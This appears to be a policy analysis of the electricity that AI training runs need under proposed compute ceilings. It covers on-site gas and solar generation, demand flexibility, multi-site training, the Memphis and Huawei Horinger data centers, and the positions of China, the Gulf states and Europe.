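EPRI's forecast is the source of many alarming figures about the power that AI training needs. It estimated that the largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts, and projected 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. It used this relation:

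growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

EPRI assumed that training compute would keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, run length by 10% to 20%, and energy efficiency by 33% to 52%. The upper figure for efficiency assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. At middle values, power grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year (4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42)).

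EPRI estimates that Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year for five years, runs would reach about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, 500 times the highest proposed ceiling. The multi-gigawatt figures are therefore for runs that every proposal would forbid.

Under a fixed ceiling, the factor of 4.2 becomes 1. If run length also stays the same, then under EPRI's efficiency assumptions the power needed for a run at the ceiling falls to between a quarter and an eighth of its initial level in five years.

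Data centers have grown about as fast as EPRI expected. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. But these sites also serve users and run experiments, so their size is weak evidence of how large training runs are.

Anthropic's figures suggest that many training runs are much smaller than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points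 out in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*.

OpenAI may also have trained a newer model with less compute than an earlier one. *Power & grid demand* lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the 4 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at most 41 megawatts of H100s or 22 megawatts of B200s for 100 days. Most of the year's Claude models would need no more than that, although heavy use of reinforcement learning would raise the figure. A late entrant with methods as good as Anthropic's could therefore train a model near the 2026 frontier with a tenth of the power needed for a run at the highest ceiling, 10^27 FLOP.

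Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A late entrant would probably have less efficient methods, so it would need more FLOP for the same ability and have more use for the extra compute a high ceiling allows.

"Most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest released models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that its next one might take about 1.5 × 10^27. A run of that size would exceed every proposed ceiling and need about 340 megawatts of B200s for 100 days.

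### Where power becomes a constraint

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, power cannot be a serious constraint. Even a year-long project that used ten times as much compute as the final training run would need only enough H100s to draw 1.2 megawatts.

At 10^25 the same pessimistic project needs 12 megawatts for its H100s, or about 14 with cooling. Even if poor utilization doubled that, it would be well under the 50 megawatts at which New York's pause on permits begins. EPRI reports that xAI's 150-megawatt cluster drew 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand, which implies a peak of about 3,000 megawatts. A 14-megawatt project would use less than half a percent of that. A particular site might lack the capacity, but a developer could find one that had it on an ordinary grid.

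Between 10^25 and 10^27, the power a project needs depends on the developer's chips and schedule. At 10^26, a year-long project needs from 27 megawatts of IT power, with B200s and MiniMax's multiple, to 120 megawatts, with H100s and OpenAI's multiple. The low end is an ordinary large data center, while the high end would face the permits and grid studies that delay large American sites.

Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, power would constrain most late entrants. A 100-day final run on H100s would take about 490 megawatts with cooling, a sixth of the Memphis utility's peak demand. B200s would reduce this to about 270 megawatts, and research would need more power on top of that. A developer that copied others' methods and spread its final run over a year could manage with much less, since the run would need 61 megawatts on B200s before cooling. It would still have to obtain about 35,000 B200s,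 or 129,000 to finish in 100 days.

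## Whether faster access to power can be bought, and at what price

A developer can usually get power sooner by paying more for it. If its servers would otherwise sit idle, starting five weeks earlier saves about as much as doubling its electricity price for a year would cost. Under a fixed compute ceiling, a late entrant has less reason to hurry and needs far less power, but it may lack the credit standing that utilities and turbine makers look for.

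### Epoch AI's argument and the replies

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues argued in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. As Ostrovsky explains in an overview, also from Epoch AI, electricity is such a small part of a data center's cost that operators can afford sources of power that are more expensive but faster than a new grid connection, such as on-site gas turbines. American power generation has stagnated for decades, but so has demand, and Ostrovsky expects supply to grow again once buyers want more.

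Critics mostly accept that AI companies can afford expensive electricity, but doubt that money can get it delivered. Works in Progress calls off-grid generation a temporary solution, because grid power is more reliable and on average cheaper. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the bottleneck is partly the grid's ability to deliver power where and when it is needed.

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) projects that American AI data centers will need 500 gigawatts by 2035 if they grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030 and then grow tenfold again. That is more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton worked in the British government's energy department for eight years and knows how hard it is to build infrastructure at short notice.

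Horton's objection applies to the industry as a whole. Even if there are too few turbines for everyone, a developer that needs 5 megawatts, or even 500, can still get turbines by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger for one late entrant than for the United States as a whole.

Companies are willing to pay for faster access to power. The energy economist Meredith Fowlie (2026), in *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, cites a count of about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation now powering American data centers, with another 90 gigawatts announced or planned. In an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment. In another SemiAnalysis article, *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues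 (2026) expect on-site generation to supply more than half of the data centers added each year by 2028. With about 2 gigawatts running and 75 on order, most of these buyers don't yet know whether their equipment will arrive on time.

### Gas turbines and engines at the site

Most on-site power plants burn pipeline gas in turbines or engines, which the operator can keep as backup once the site is connected to the grid.

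*The sprint*, an analysis by the Dutch bank Rabobank, puts the cost of on-site power at 10 to 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 9 to 9.5 cents from the grid. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, compare the main types of equipment. The table combines their figures with Rabobank's for fuel cells and large turbines.

| Equipment | Purchase cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation |
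|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months, less if used | quick |
| Piston engines | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months | up to 10 months for larger models |
| Fuel cells | $3,000 to $4,000 | about 90 days | a few weeks |
| Large turbines | no figure | 3 to 7 years | 24 to 30 months |

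Fuel cells are the fastest to get but the most expensive. They turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit little air pollution besides carbon dioxide and are easier to permit. The large turbines that utilities use are the most fuel-efficient, but they take too long to get for a developer in a hurry.

On-site power costs more mainly because the plant needs spare generators. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time because it has thousands of power plants that can back one another up. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 200-megawatt data center would need nine 30-megawatt turbines to match that reliability, with seven running, one in reserve in case of a failure and one free for maintenance. At their prices, the nine turbines would cost about $460 million to $540 million. The data center itself would cost $6 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per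 gigawatt of total site power, so the power plant would add 8% or 9%.

A developer can save some money at a site used only for training by installing fewer spare generators. Large clusters break down often enough that training software has to cope with interruptions anyway.

Training also makes a small power plant harder to run. Chips draw more power while they multiply numbers than while they move data, and thousands of them switch between the two at the same time, within milliseconds. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* cites Google data showing swings of about 15 megawatts at an AI data center and 1.5 megawatts at an ordinary one. A large grid absorbs these swings more easily than a few generators can. On a small plant they can trip breakers, so operators add batteries or heavy flywheels to smooth the load.

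Permits and factory capacity limit how much sooner a developer can get power by paying more. An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more, even in Texas. The largest turbine makers are booked years ahead. One of them, GE Vernova, planned to raise production to 24 gigawatts a year, which would only return it to its output of 2007 to 2016. Manufacturers remember two earlier booms that ended badly. Only four Western companies make most of the turbine blades.

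High prices have attracted new suppliers. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a $1.25 billion turbine order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. But Boom was still testing its engine in late 2025 and aimed to produce only 200 megawatts in 2027. Higher bids can move one developer ahead of another immediately, but they take years to increase the supply of turbines.

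### The Memphis data center

xAI's first data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, is the best-known case of a company buying speed. Its original 8-megawatt grid connection could supply only about a twentieth of what its 100,000 chips needed, so xAI relied on its 422 megawatts of gas turbines. According to Ostrovsky, it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

xAI rented most of its generators instead of ordering new ones, which let it skip the factory queue. Solaris Energy Infrastructure rented it 16-megawatt turbines small enough to move on ordinary trucks, and VoltaGrid supplied 34 truck-mounted systems with gas engines. Tesla batteries smoothed the swings in demand.

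The turbines were meant to become emergency backup once the grid connection was ready. By October 2025 the site had grown to 350 megawatts and was buying grid electricity off-peak and running its own generators when other customers' demand was high, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME* found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. The timing suggests that the turbines were responsible, although a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other sources. Proper controls would have added cost and perhaps time, so xAI's price and speed are not a fair guide to what a more careful developer could achieve.

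xAI chose a site near a state border for its next power plant to improve its chances of getting a permit early. Pandey and colleagues report that Tennessee could not issue a permit in time, but Mississippi approved a plant of about a gigawatt.

xAI's Memphis data center shows that a company with enough money can get power in months. It is weaker evidence of what a late entrant could do today, because xAI was among the first to rent generators on this scale. Pandey and colleagues describe rental as quick only if equipment is available, and many more companies now want that equipment.

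### Solar panels with batteries

Solar panels need no pipeline, but even in a sunny region they average only about a fifth to a quarter of their rated output. A megawatt of steady demand therefore takes four or five megawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. Batteries usually run out after a few hours, and covering a week of cloud with them would be very expensive.

*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) proposes off-grid sites that get 90% of their electricity from solar and 10% from natural gas. The gas generators run during the rare long periods when the panels and batteries fall short. North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* estimates that electricity from such a system costs 2.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour than electricity from gas alone, while a system with 44% renewable power costs about the same as gas alone. Adding 2.3 cents to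 Rabobank's range for on-site power gives roughly 12 to 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, though the two sources may have used different assumptions.

A late-2024 report by a team that included researchers from Stripe, Anthropic and Tesla estimated that a large off-grid solar site could start operating in around two years. In a passage reposted by Shadow, a user of the forum Lemmy, the team allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, so the full range is two to four years and the estimate is at the fast end.

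That is much slower than Memphis but faster than many grid connections. It fits Newkirk and colleagues' finding that solar with batteries is often the cheapest choice once a developer counts the value of computing lost to delay. The advantage over gas is smaller than the 90% suggests. The design saves a lot of fuel, but it still needs nearly as many generators as a gas-only plant because they may have to carry most of the load during a long cloudy spell.

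### Data centers that cut their demand at peaks

The cheapest way to get power sooner is to use the spare capacity that the grid has outside its few peak hours. If a data center promises to cut its demand in those hours, the grid may not need new power plants to serve it.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand this way if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use. That equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, or 44 hours at half power. The average interruption would last 1.7 hours.

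Training can pause during a shutdown because developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and can resume from it. Twenty-two hours of shutdown a year would come in about 13 interruptions. Even if each restart took an extra hour, the site would lose only 35 hours a year, or 0.4%. On Epoch AI's figures, this would waste about $25,000 of server time a year per megawatt of IT power, whereas doubling the price of electricity would add about $590,000. If every interruption fell within one 100-day run, the run would finish about a day and a half late.

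ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) makes the broader claim that many AI workloads can move to another time or place when electricity is expensive. Serving users is harder to interrupt than training because they expect immediate answers, but a company with several sites could send their requests from one site to another.

Ostrovsky is more cautious and points out that data centers would already do this if it were easy. The promise has value only if the utility can rely on it, and the rules for flexible customers are still new. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, so the lines near a particular site may have no spare capacity. A late entrant would have to find a site with room on the local network and a utility willing to sign such a contract.

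### One run spread over many sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer could train one model across several. A design Epoch AI worked out in October 2025 would use 10 gigawatts at 23 American gas plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50 times the highest proposed ceiling, would take about 100 days.

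The sites would divide the training data. In each step, every site works through its share and calculates how the numbers in the model should change. The sites then exchange these results, and each applies the combined change to its own copy of the model.

The exchange has to be fast enough that the chips don't spend long waiting:

1. The run would process 2,000 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in batches of about 1.1 billion. Larger batches would bring sharply diminishing returns. This gives 1.8 million steps.
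2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
3. Epoch AI allows the exchange about 5% of that, or a quarter of a second.
4. Light needs about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber, so distance is a minor problem. The amount of data matters more. A connection of 6 million gigabits per second would complete the exchange in about 220 milliseconds.

That is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and another $150 billion for the server racks. Nvidia has tested the basic method by training a model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

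Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single sites and to split training runs across several sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place. Long-distance links can fail, splitting a run makes the software more complicated, and every site needs its own permits and workers. A future training method might also need faster communication than a scattered cluster can provide.

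Splitting a capped run across sites would be useful mainly at 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run of that size on H100s needs 490 megawatts, which could come from ten sites of 49 megawatts, each below the size at which New York's pause on permits applies. Epoch AI estimates that burying fiber costs $53,000 per kilometer, so 1,000 kilometers would cost $53 million, about 1% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. At 10^25 FLOP, burying the same length of fiber would cost more than the entire facility, and one small site has enough power for the run.

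Training over the ordinary internet would avoid digging a trench for new cable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that this is technically feasible even at the frontier, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power to reach it this decade. Home connections are slow, with typical upload speeds of around 60 megabits per second.

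### How many weeks repay the premium

Whether faster access to power is worth paying for depends on how much the delay costs. In Epoch AI's model, doubling the electricity price would add $0.59 million a year per megawatt of IT power.

Servers and networking cost $6.2 million per megawatt a year, or $119,000 a week. If they are already in place and waiting for power, the owner loses that amount every week. A year of doubled electricity prices costs as much as five weeks of idle servers:

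weeks to repay the premium = extra electricity cost ÷ weekly cost of idle servers = $590,000 ÷ $119,000 ≈ 5

The next table repeats the calculation for other premiums. The first three rows use premiums from Rabobank's range, which compares on-site power with grid power.

| Extra cost per kilowatt-hour | Extra cost per megawatt a year | Weeks of earlier start that repay one year | Weeks that repay five years |
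|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents (Rabobank, smallest gap) | $36,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 cents (Rabobank, middle) | $280,000 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 7.5 cents (Rabobank, largest gap) | $530,000 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 8.3 cents (doubled price) | $590,000 | 5 | 25 |
| 16.7 cents (tripled price) | $1.2 million | 10 | 50 |

On-site power that brings the start forward by a year would pay for itself in every row, even if the owner never got a grid connection and paid the premium for the servers' full five-year life. At triple the price, it would only just pay for itself.

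How much time a company must save to justify paying more for power depends on how long its servers stay useful. If they last three years, each idle week costs more, and avoiding three such weeks covers the extra cost of a year of doubled electricity prices. If they last seven years, it takes almost seven weeks. Companies' estimates of server life are partly convention. Complex Systems' *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* attributes the usual five to six years to guesses from recent history and to what accountants think the tax authorities will accept.

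A company that rents out its chips has even more reason to hurry. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, so about three weeks of extra revenue would pay for a year of doubled electricity prices. The result is less favorable for the 100-megawatt site modeled by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, because the higher price lasts for the site's whole life. On their figures, the owner would have to open about 42 weeks earlier to make up for the doubling.

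All of these sums apply only if the servers have arrived or customers are waiting. A developer that knows its power will be late can delay its chip deliveries to avoid paying for idle servers. Large companies often don't do this, because they order chips long in advance and fear losing their place in the queue. A late entrant planning a single training run is freer to buy its chips last.

### Paying for speed under a fixed ceiling

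With a fixed compute ceiling, waiting can save money. On a shared site with B200 chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $410 million at current prices. If price-performance improves by 49% in the next year and energy efficiency by 40%, the same run will cost about $280 million. Doubling the electricity price for a run today adds only $29 million. A developer that pays double for electricity to start a year early spends about $160 million more than one that waits. Four-fifths of that difference comes from giving up the savings on chips and facilities.

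Hardware price-performance grew by only 6% in the year to mid-2024. At that rate, the saving on hardware would be $17 million instead of $100 million. The developer would also have to do without the model for a year. A government might consider $160 million a reasonable price for that year, but a small company without customers probably would not.

Faster access to power is easier to buy for most capped runs because they are small. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s needs about 5 megawatts, including cooling. Two of the 4.5-megawatt gas engines that Pandey and colleagues describe could supply it. Together they would cost $15 million to $18 million, and each fits in a container. With B200s, one engine would be enough. A developer could also look for an existing building with a connection of this size, such as a closed factory, which is far easier to find than a gigawatt site. A 10^24 FLOP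 run of the same length needs only half a megawatt, which many commercial buildings already have.

To complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days on H100s, a late entrant would need more power than all 422 megawatts of turbines in Memphis could supply. If it used B200s and took a year, it would need about 73 megawatts, including cooling. Five of the 16-megawatt turbines that xAI rented could supply that, plus one or two spares.

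Credit could be a bigger obstacle than price. A utility that builds lines and substations for one customer loses money if that customer goes bankrupt. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build their data centers. Google guarantees the financing of data centers for Anthropic, according to Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars*. A new company planning a single training run would look riskier than OpenAI or Anthropic. Turbine makers also ask for nonrefundable payments to reserve production years ahead.

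Governments can usually borrow more easily than companies, and some can order a utility to act. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* concludes that an American national project could power a training run far above any proposed compute ceiling, and that chips would be a tighter limit than electricity for some time.

A firm without such backing can rent computing from a company that already has power, and so would not need its own turbine, permit or grid connection. At $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $13 million to $15 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, and the firm would have to find a provider with 290,000 H100s available for 100 days.

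## Which late entrants lack power and which lack chips

China has far more electricity than its AI developers can use, but too few advanced chips. In much of Europe, buyers can import chips sooner than they can get a large grid connection. The Gulf states have energy and money but depend on American export licenses for chips. A country with a small grid may be short of chips, power and money.

### The Horinger data center

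Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with the G7 countries and their partners at each stage of the AI supply chain. They rate China as the leader in energy and the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors. The best-documented example of this combination is a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer.

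Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that Huawei's Horinger data center has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and cost $6.4 billion. It is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. But Cottier and Bye estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that it has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest in the world.

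Huawei does not publish these figures, so Cottier and Bye estimated them from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers inside could draw. Four completed buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that three of the four were running. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the buildings probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The result is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

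The figure of 170 megawatts is much lower than 286 partly because the fourth building had not opened. Epoch AI also assumed that only 76% of the racks hold servers, the reported rate for data centers in the surrounding district. A chip shortage would leave racks empty, but they could also be empty because customers have not arrived yet. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives both as reasons why many Chinese data centers sit idle.

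China's plentiful power did not make Horinger quick to build. Huawei started clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Memphis site went from land clearing to its first 239 megawatts in less than eight months, and reached 946 megawatts in under 16 months. Its owner started with an existing building and used its own gas turbines. This compares only two sites, and Huawei had less reason to hurry because it had fewer chips to install.

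### What weaker chips do to power and facility costs

Dividing IT power by computing capacity gives the electrical capacity each site needs per unit of computing. The table includes the older Memphis site, using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.2 |
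| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. This ratio mostly reflects the machines' specifications, because nobody outside Huawei has metered the site. ChinaTalk's figures give nearly the same ratio. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, draws about 600 kilowatts, or 2.05 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's GB200 rack draws 145 kilowatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

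Epoch AI's cost estimates contain no separate information about Chinese prices. They put all three sites at about $38 million per megawatt, the same as in Epoch AI's model of an American data center. The gap in estimated cost per H100-equivalent, $79,000 at Horinger and $32,000 at Colossus 2, therefore reflects the equally large gap in power per H100-equivalent.

Those prices are lower. ChinaTalk puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States, and industrial electricity at 6 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Epoch AI's power and facility costs fall in the same proportions, a kilowatt of IT capacity costs about 15 cents an hour in China, compared with 24.5 cents in the American model. Multiplying by the kilowatts in the table gives:

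- Horinger: 2.1 × 15.2 cents = 32 cents per H100-equivalent per hour
- Colossus 2: 0.85 × 24.5 cents = 21 cents per H100-equivalent per hour

Power and facilities thus cost about 50% more per FLOP at Horinger than at Colossus 2. At 50% utilization, the cost floor for a run of 10^25 FLOP would be $1.8 million at Horinger and $1.2 million at Colossus 2. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, it would be about $180 million at Horinger and $117 million at Colossus 2.

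ChinaTalk's comparison of two 400-megawatt sites implies a smaller gap. The American site would hold up to 2,154 Nvidia racks, and the Chinese site would hold 520 Huawei systems, each more powerful than an Nvidia rack. ChinaTalk measured computing by how fast memory can feed the chips, which favors Huawei, and found that the Chinese site would do 52% as much as the American one. Construction and three years of electricity would cost $2.75 billion in China and $4.6 billion in the United States, or about 16% more per unit of computing in China. Cheap construction and electricity make up for most of the Huawei chips' inefficiency, and the remaining difference is too small to keep a Chinese developer from reaching any of the ceilings.

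The gap may widen, however. Huawei plans to fill Horinger's next building with its new Ascend 950 chips by early 2028. Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 kilowatts for each. That would raise the site's average to 2.5 kilowatts, while Colossus 2 would stay near 0.84. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance, so they understate the Ascend 950, whose main improvement is in memory. Even so, the estimate that energy efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year is based mostly on Nvidia's chips, and the cost floor may fall more slowly for a developer that depends on Huawei.

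### How much power China adds

Journalists have started to call the difference in power supply between China and the United States an "electron gap", a term also used in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). China had 3,891 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, up 16.1% from a year earlier, according to the *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). That implies growth of about 540 gigawatts in one year. *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2026) reports that the United States added 53 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2002.

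The tenfold difference needs some correction. The American figure includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it, and leaves out rooftop solar. More than 430 gigawatts of China's growth was wind and solar, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A data center cannot rely on wind and solar at every hour.

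China is still far ahead in power plants that can run at any time. Its thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, grew by about 91 gigawatts in 2025. The United States added less than 11 gigawatts of capacity other than solar panels and batteries. Under the percentages PJM uses to estimate dependable capacity, China's new coal, wind and solar plants would count for roughly 160 gigawatts. This estimate is rough because PJM's percentages fit American demand peaks, not Chinese ones, but it is more than 900 times the IT power at Horinger.

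The difference is shrinking. Yicai's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* reports that the China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects China to add about 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026. American developers plan to add 86 gigawatts, though some of that will probably be delayed.

Data centers also compete with other users for electricity. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, to 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours. If Horinger ran at full power all year, it would use less than 0.5% of that increase.

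### How many chips China would need

At 40% utilization, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform almost exactly 10^27 FLOP in a year. This one operating Chinese data center could therefore complete a run at the highest proposed ceiling in about a year with the chips it already has, if Huawei used it for nothing else. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take less than four days. Across Cottier and Bye's range, the 10^27 run would take from about seven months to a little over two years.

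A developer that wanted to finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days would need about 385,000 Ascend 910Cs and more than 600 megawatts. China could supply the power, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 of these chips by March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. That run would take 42% of them, and many companies share the rest. At 10^25 FLOP, the same schedule would take fewer than 4,000 chips, or 0.4% of those sold.

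Utilization could be below 40%. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented, and that large clusters of its chips have historically achieved poor utilization. At 20% utilization, the run at Horinger would take two years. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950 chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, but to use them only to serve users.

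Other developers do train on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center with only domestic chips, has switched on part of it, and will train its GLM models there. Z.ai also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. If those are 910Cs, one cluster could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. However, the data center may not contain enough chips to use a gigawatt, and DeepSeek's schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

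The chip shortage is mainly due to export controls, which keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the best chipmaking machines. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei. Fast memory is also scarce, but Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease by 2028, when each chip's low performance will start to matter more.

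Imports would change this quickly. The Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and ChinaTalk calculates that a 400-megawatt Chinese site full of H200s could do 91% as much training work as an American site with GB200s. It warns that limited supply and strict licenses may keep most Chinese sites from getting them.

Under a fixed ceiling, China can use extra electricity, floor space and time to make up for slow chips. This works only for a country that can get chips of some kind.

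### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have their own fuel, cheap capital and governments that can order a utility to connect a site. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. If the first 200 megawatts powered B200 chips, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four and a half months.

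Announcements do not reliably show what is running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures with company statements for two sites, including a data center in Ajman owned by the Emirati company Khazna. It found inconsistencies between the statements and the activity on the ground, and concluded that official construction timelines and permits are not reliable enough on their own.

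Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. As of November 2026, the five largest sites by planned power were all American, and the smallest of the five had a planned capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. The planned 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would be more than twice the size of the largest, so most of it has evidently not met that standard. The ranking could also miss sites, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

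The Gulf states are shorter of chips than of power because they import chips and the American government decides how many they get. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The GB300 performs about as well as the B200, and 35,000 B200s need a year to complete 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling. Each authorization was therefore just large enough for one such run, with no chips left for experiments or customers. The same chips could complete 10^25 FLOP in under four days.

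The power for 35,000 such chips, about 73 megawatts with cooling, is a small load in either country. Hot summers raise the cost of cooling, but the increase is negligible compared with the price of the chips. A Gulf developer could not easily buy Chinese chips instead, because Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad while it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

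The war with Iran that began in February 2026 added a physical risk. In early March, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. A company that serves users from several sites can shift its work to another site after an attack. A large training run in a single building can restart from a checkpoint, but only if enough chips survive or are available elsewhere. Splitting the chips among several sites would reduce the damage from one strike but require more buildings, fiber and air defense.

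A small run is much less exposed to the war. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP on B200s needs only about 2.6 megawatts with cooling, so a government could host it almost anywhere, including abroad. The war therefore matters most for runs of 10^27 FLOP, where export licenses already matter.

### Europe and other rich importers

European buyers can get Nvidia's chips, and their governments and largest companies can pay for them. But Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put industrial electricity prices at two to three times the American level. By the earlier estimate, tripling the price of electricity raises the full cost of computing by about 14%.

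Getting connected to the grid is harder. Ember, an energy think tank, reported in 2025 that new data centers in Europe's main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) wait an average of seven to ten years for a connection. A training site can avoid these hubs by locating in places such as northern Sweden and Norway, where hydropower is plentiful and prices are lower.

Ireland has a small electricity market, and data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. The grid operator, EirGrid, had already stopped considering new connections around Dublin until about 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator decided that large new data centers must provide generation or storage that can match their demand. The developer of a large new data center would therefore have to buy a power plant or batteries as well as a connection.

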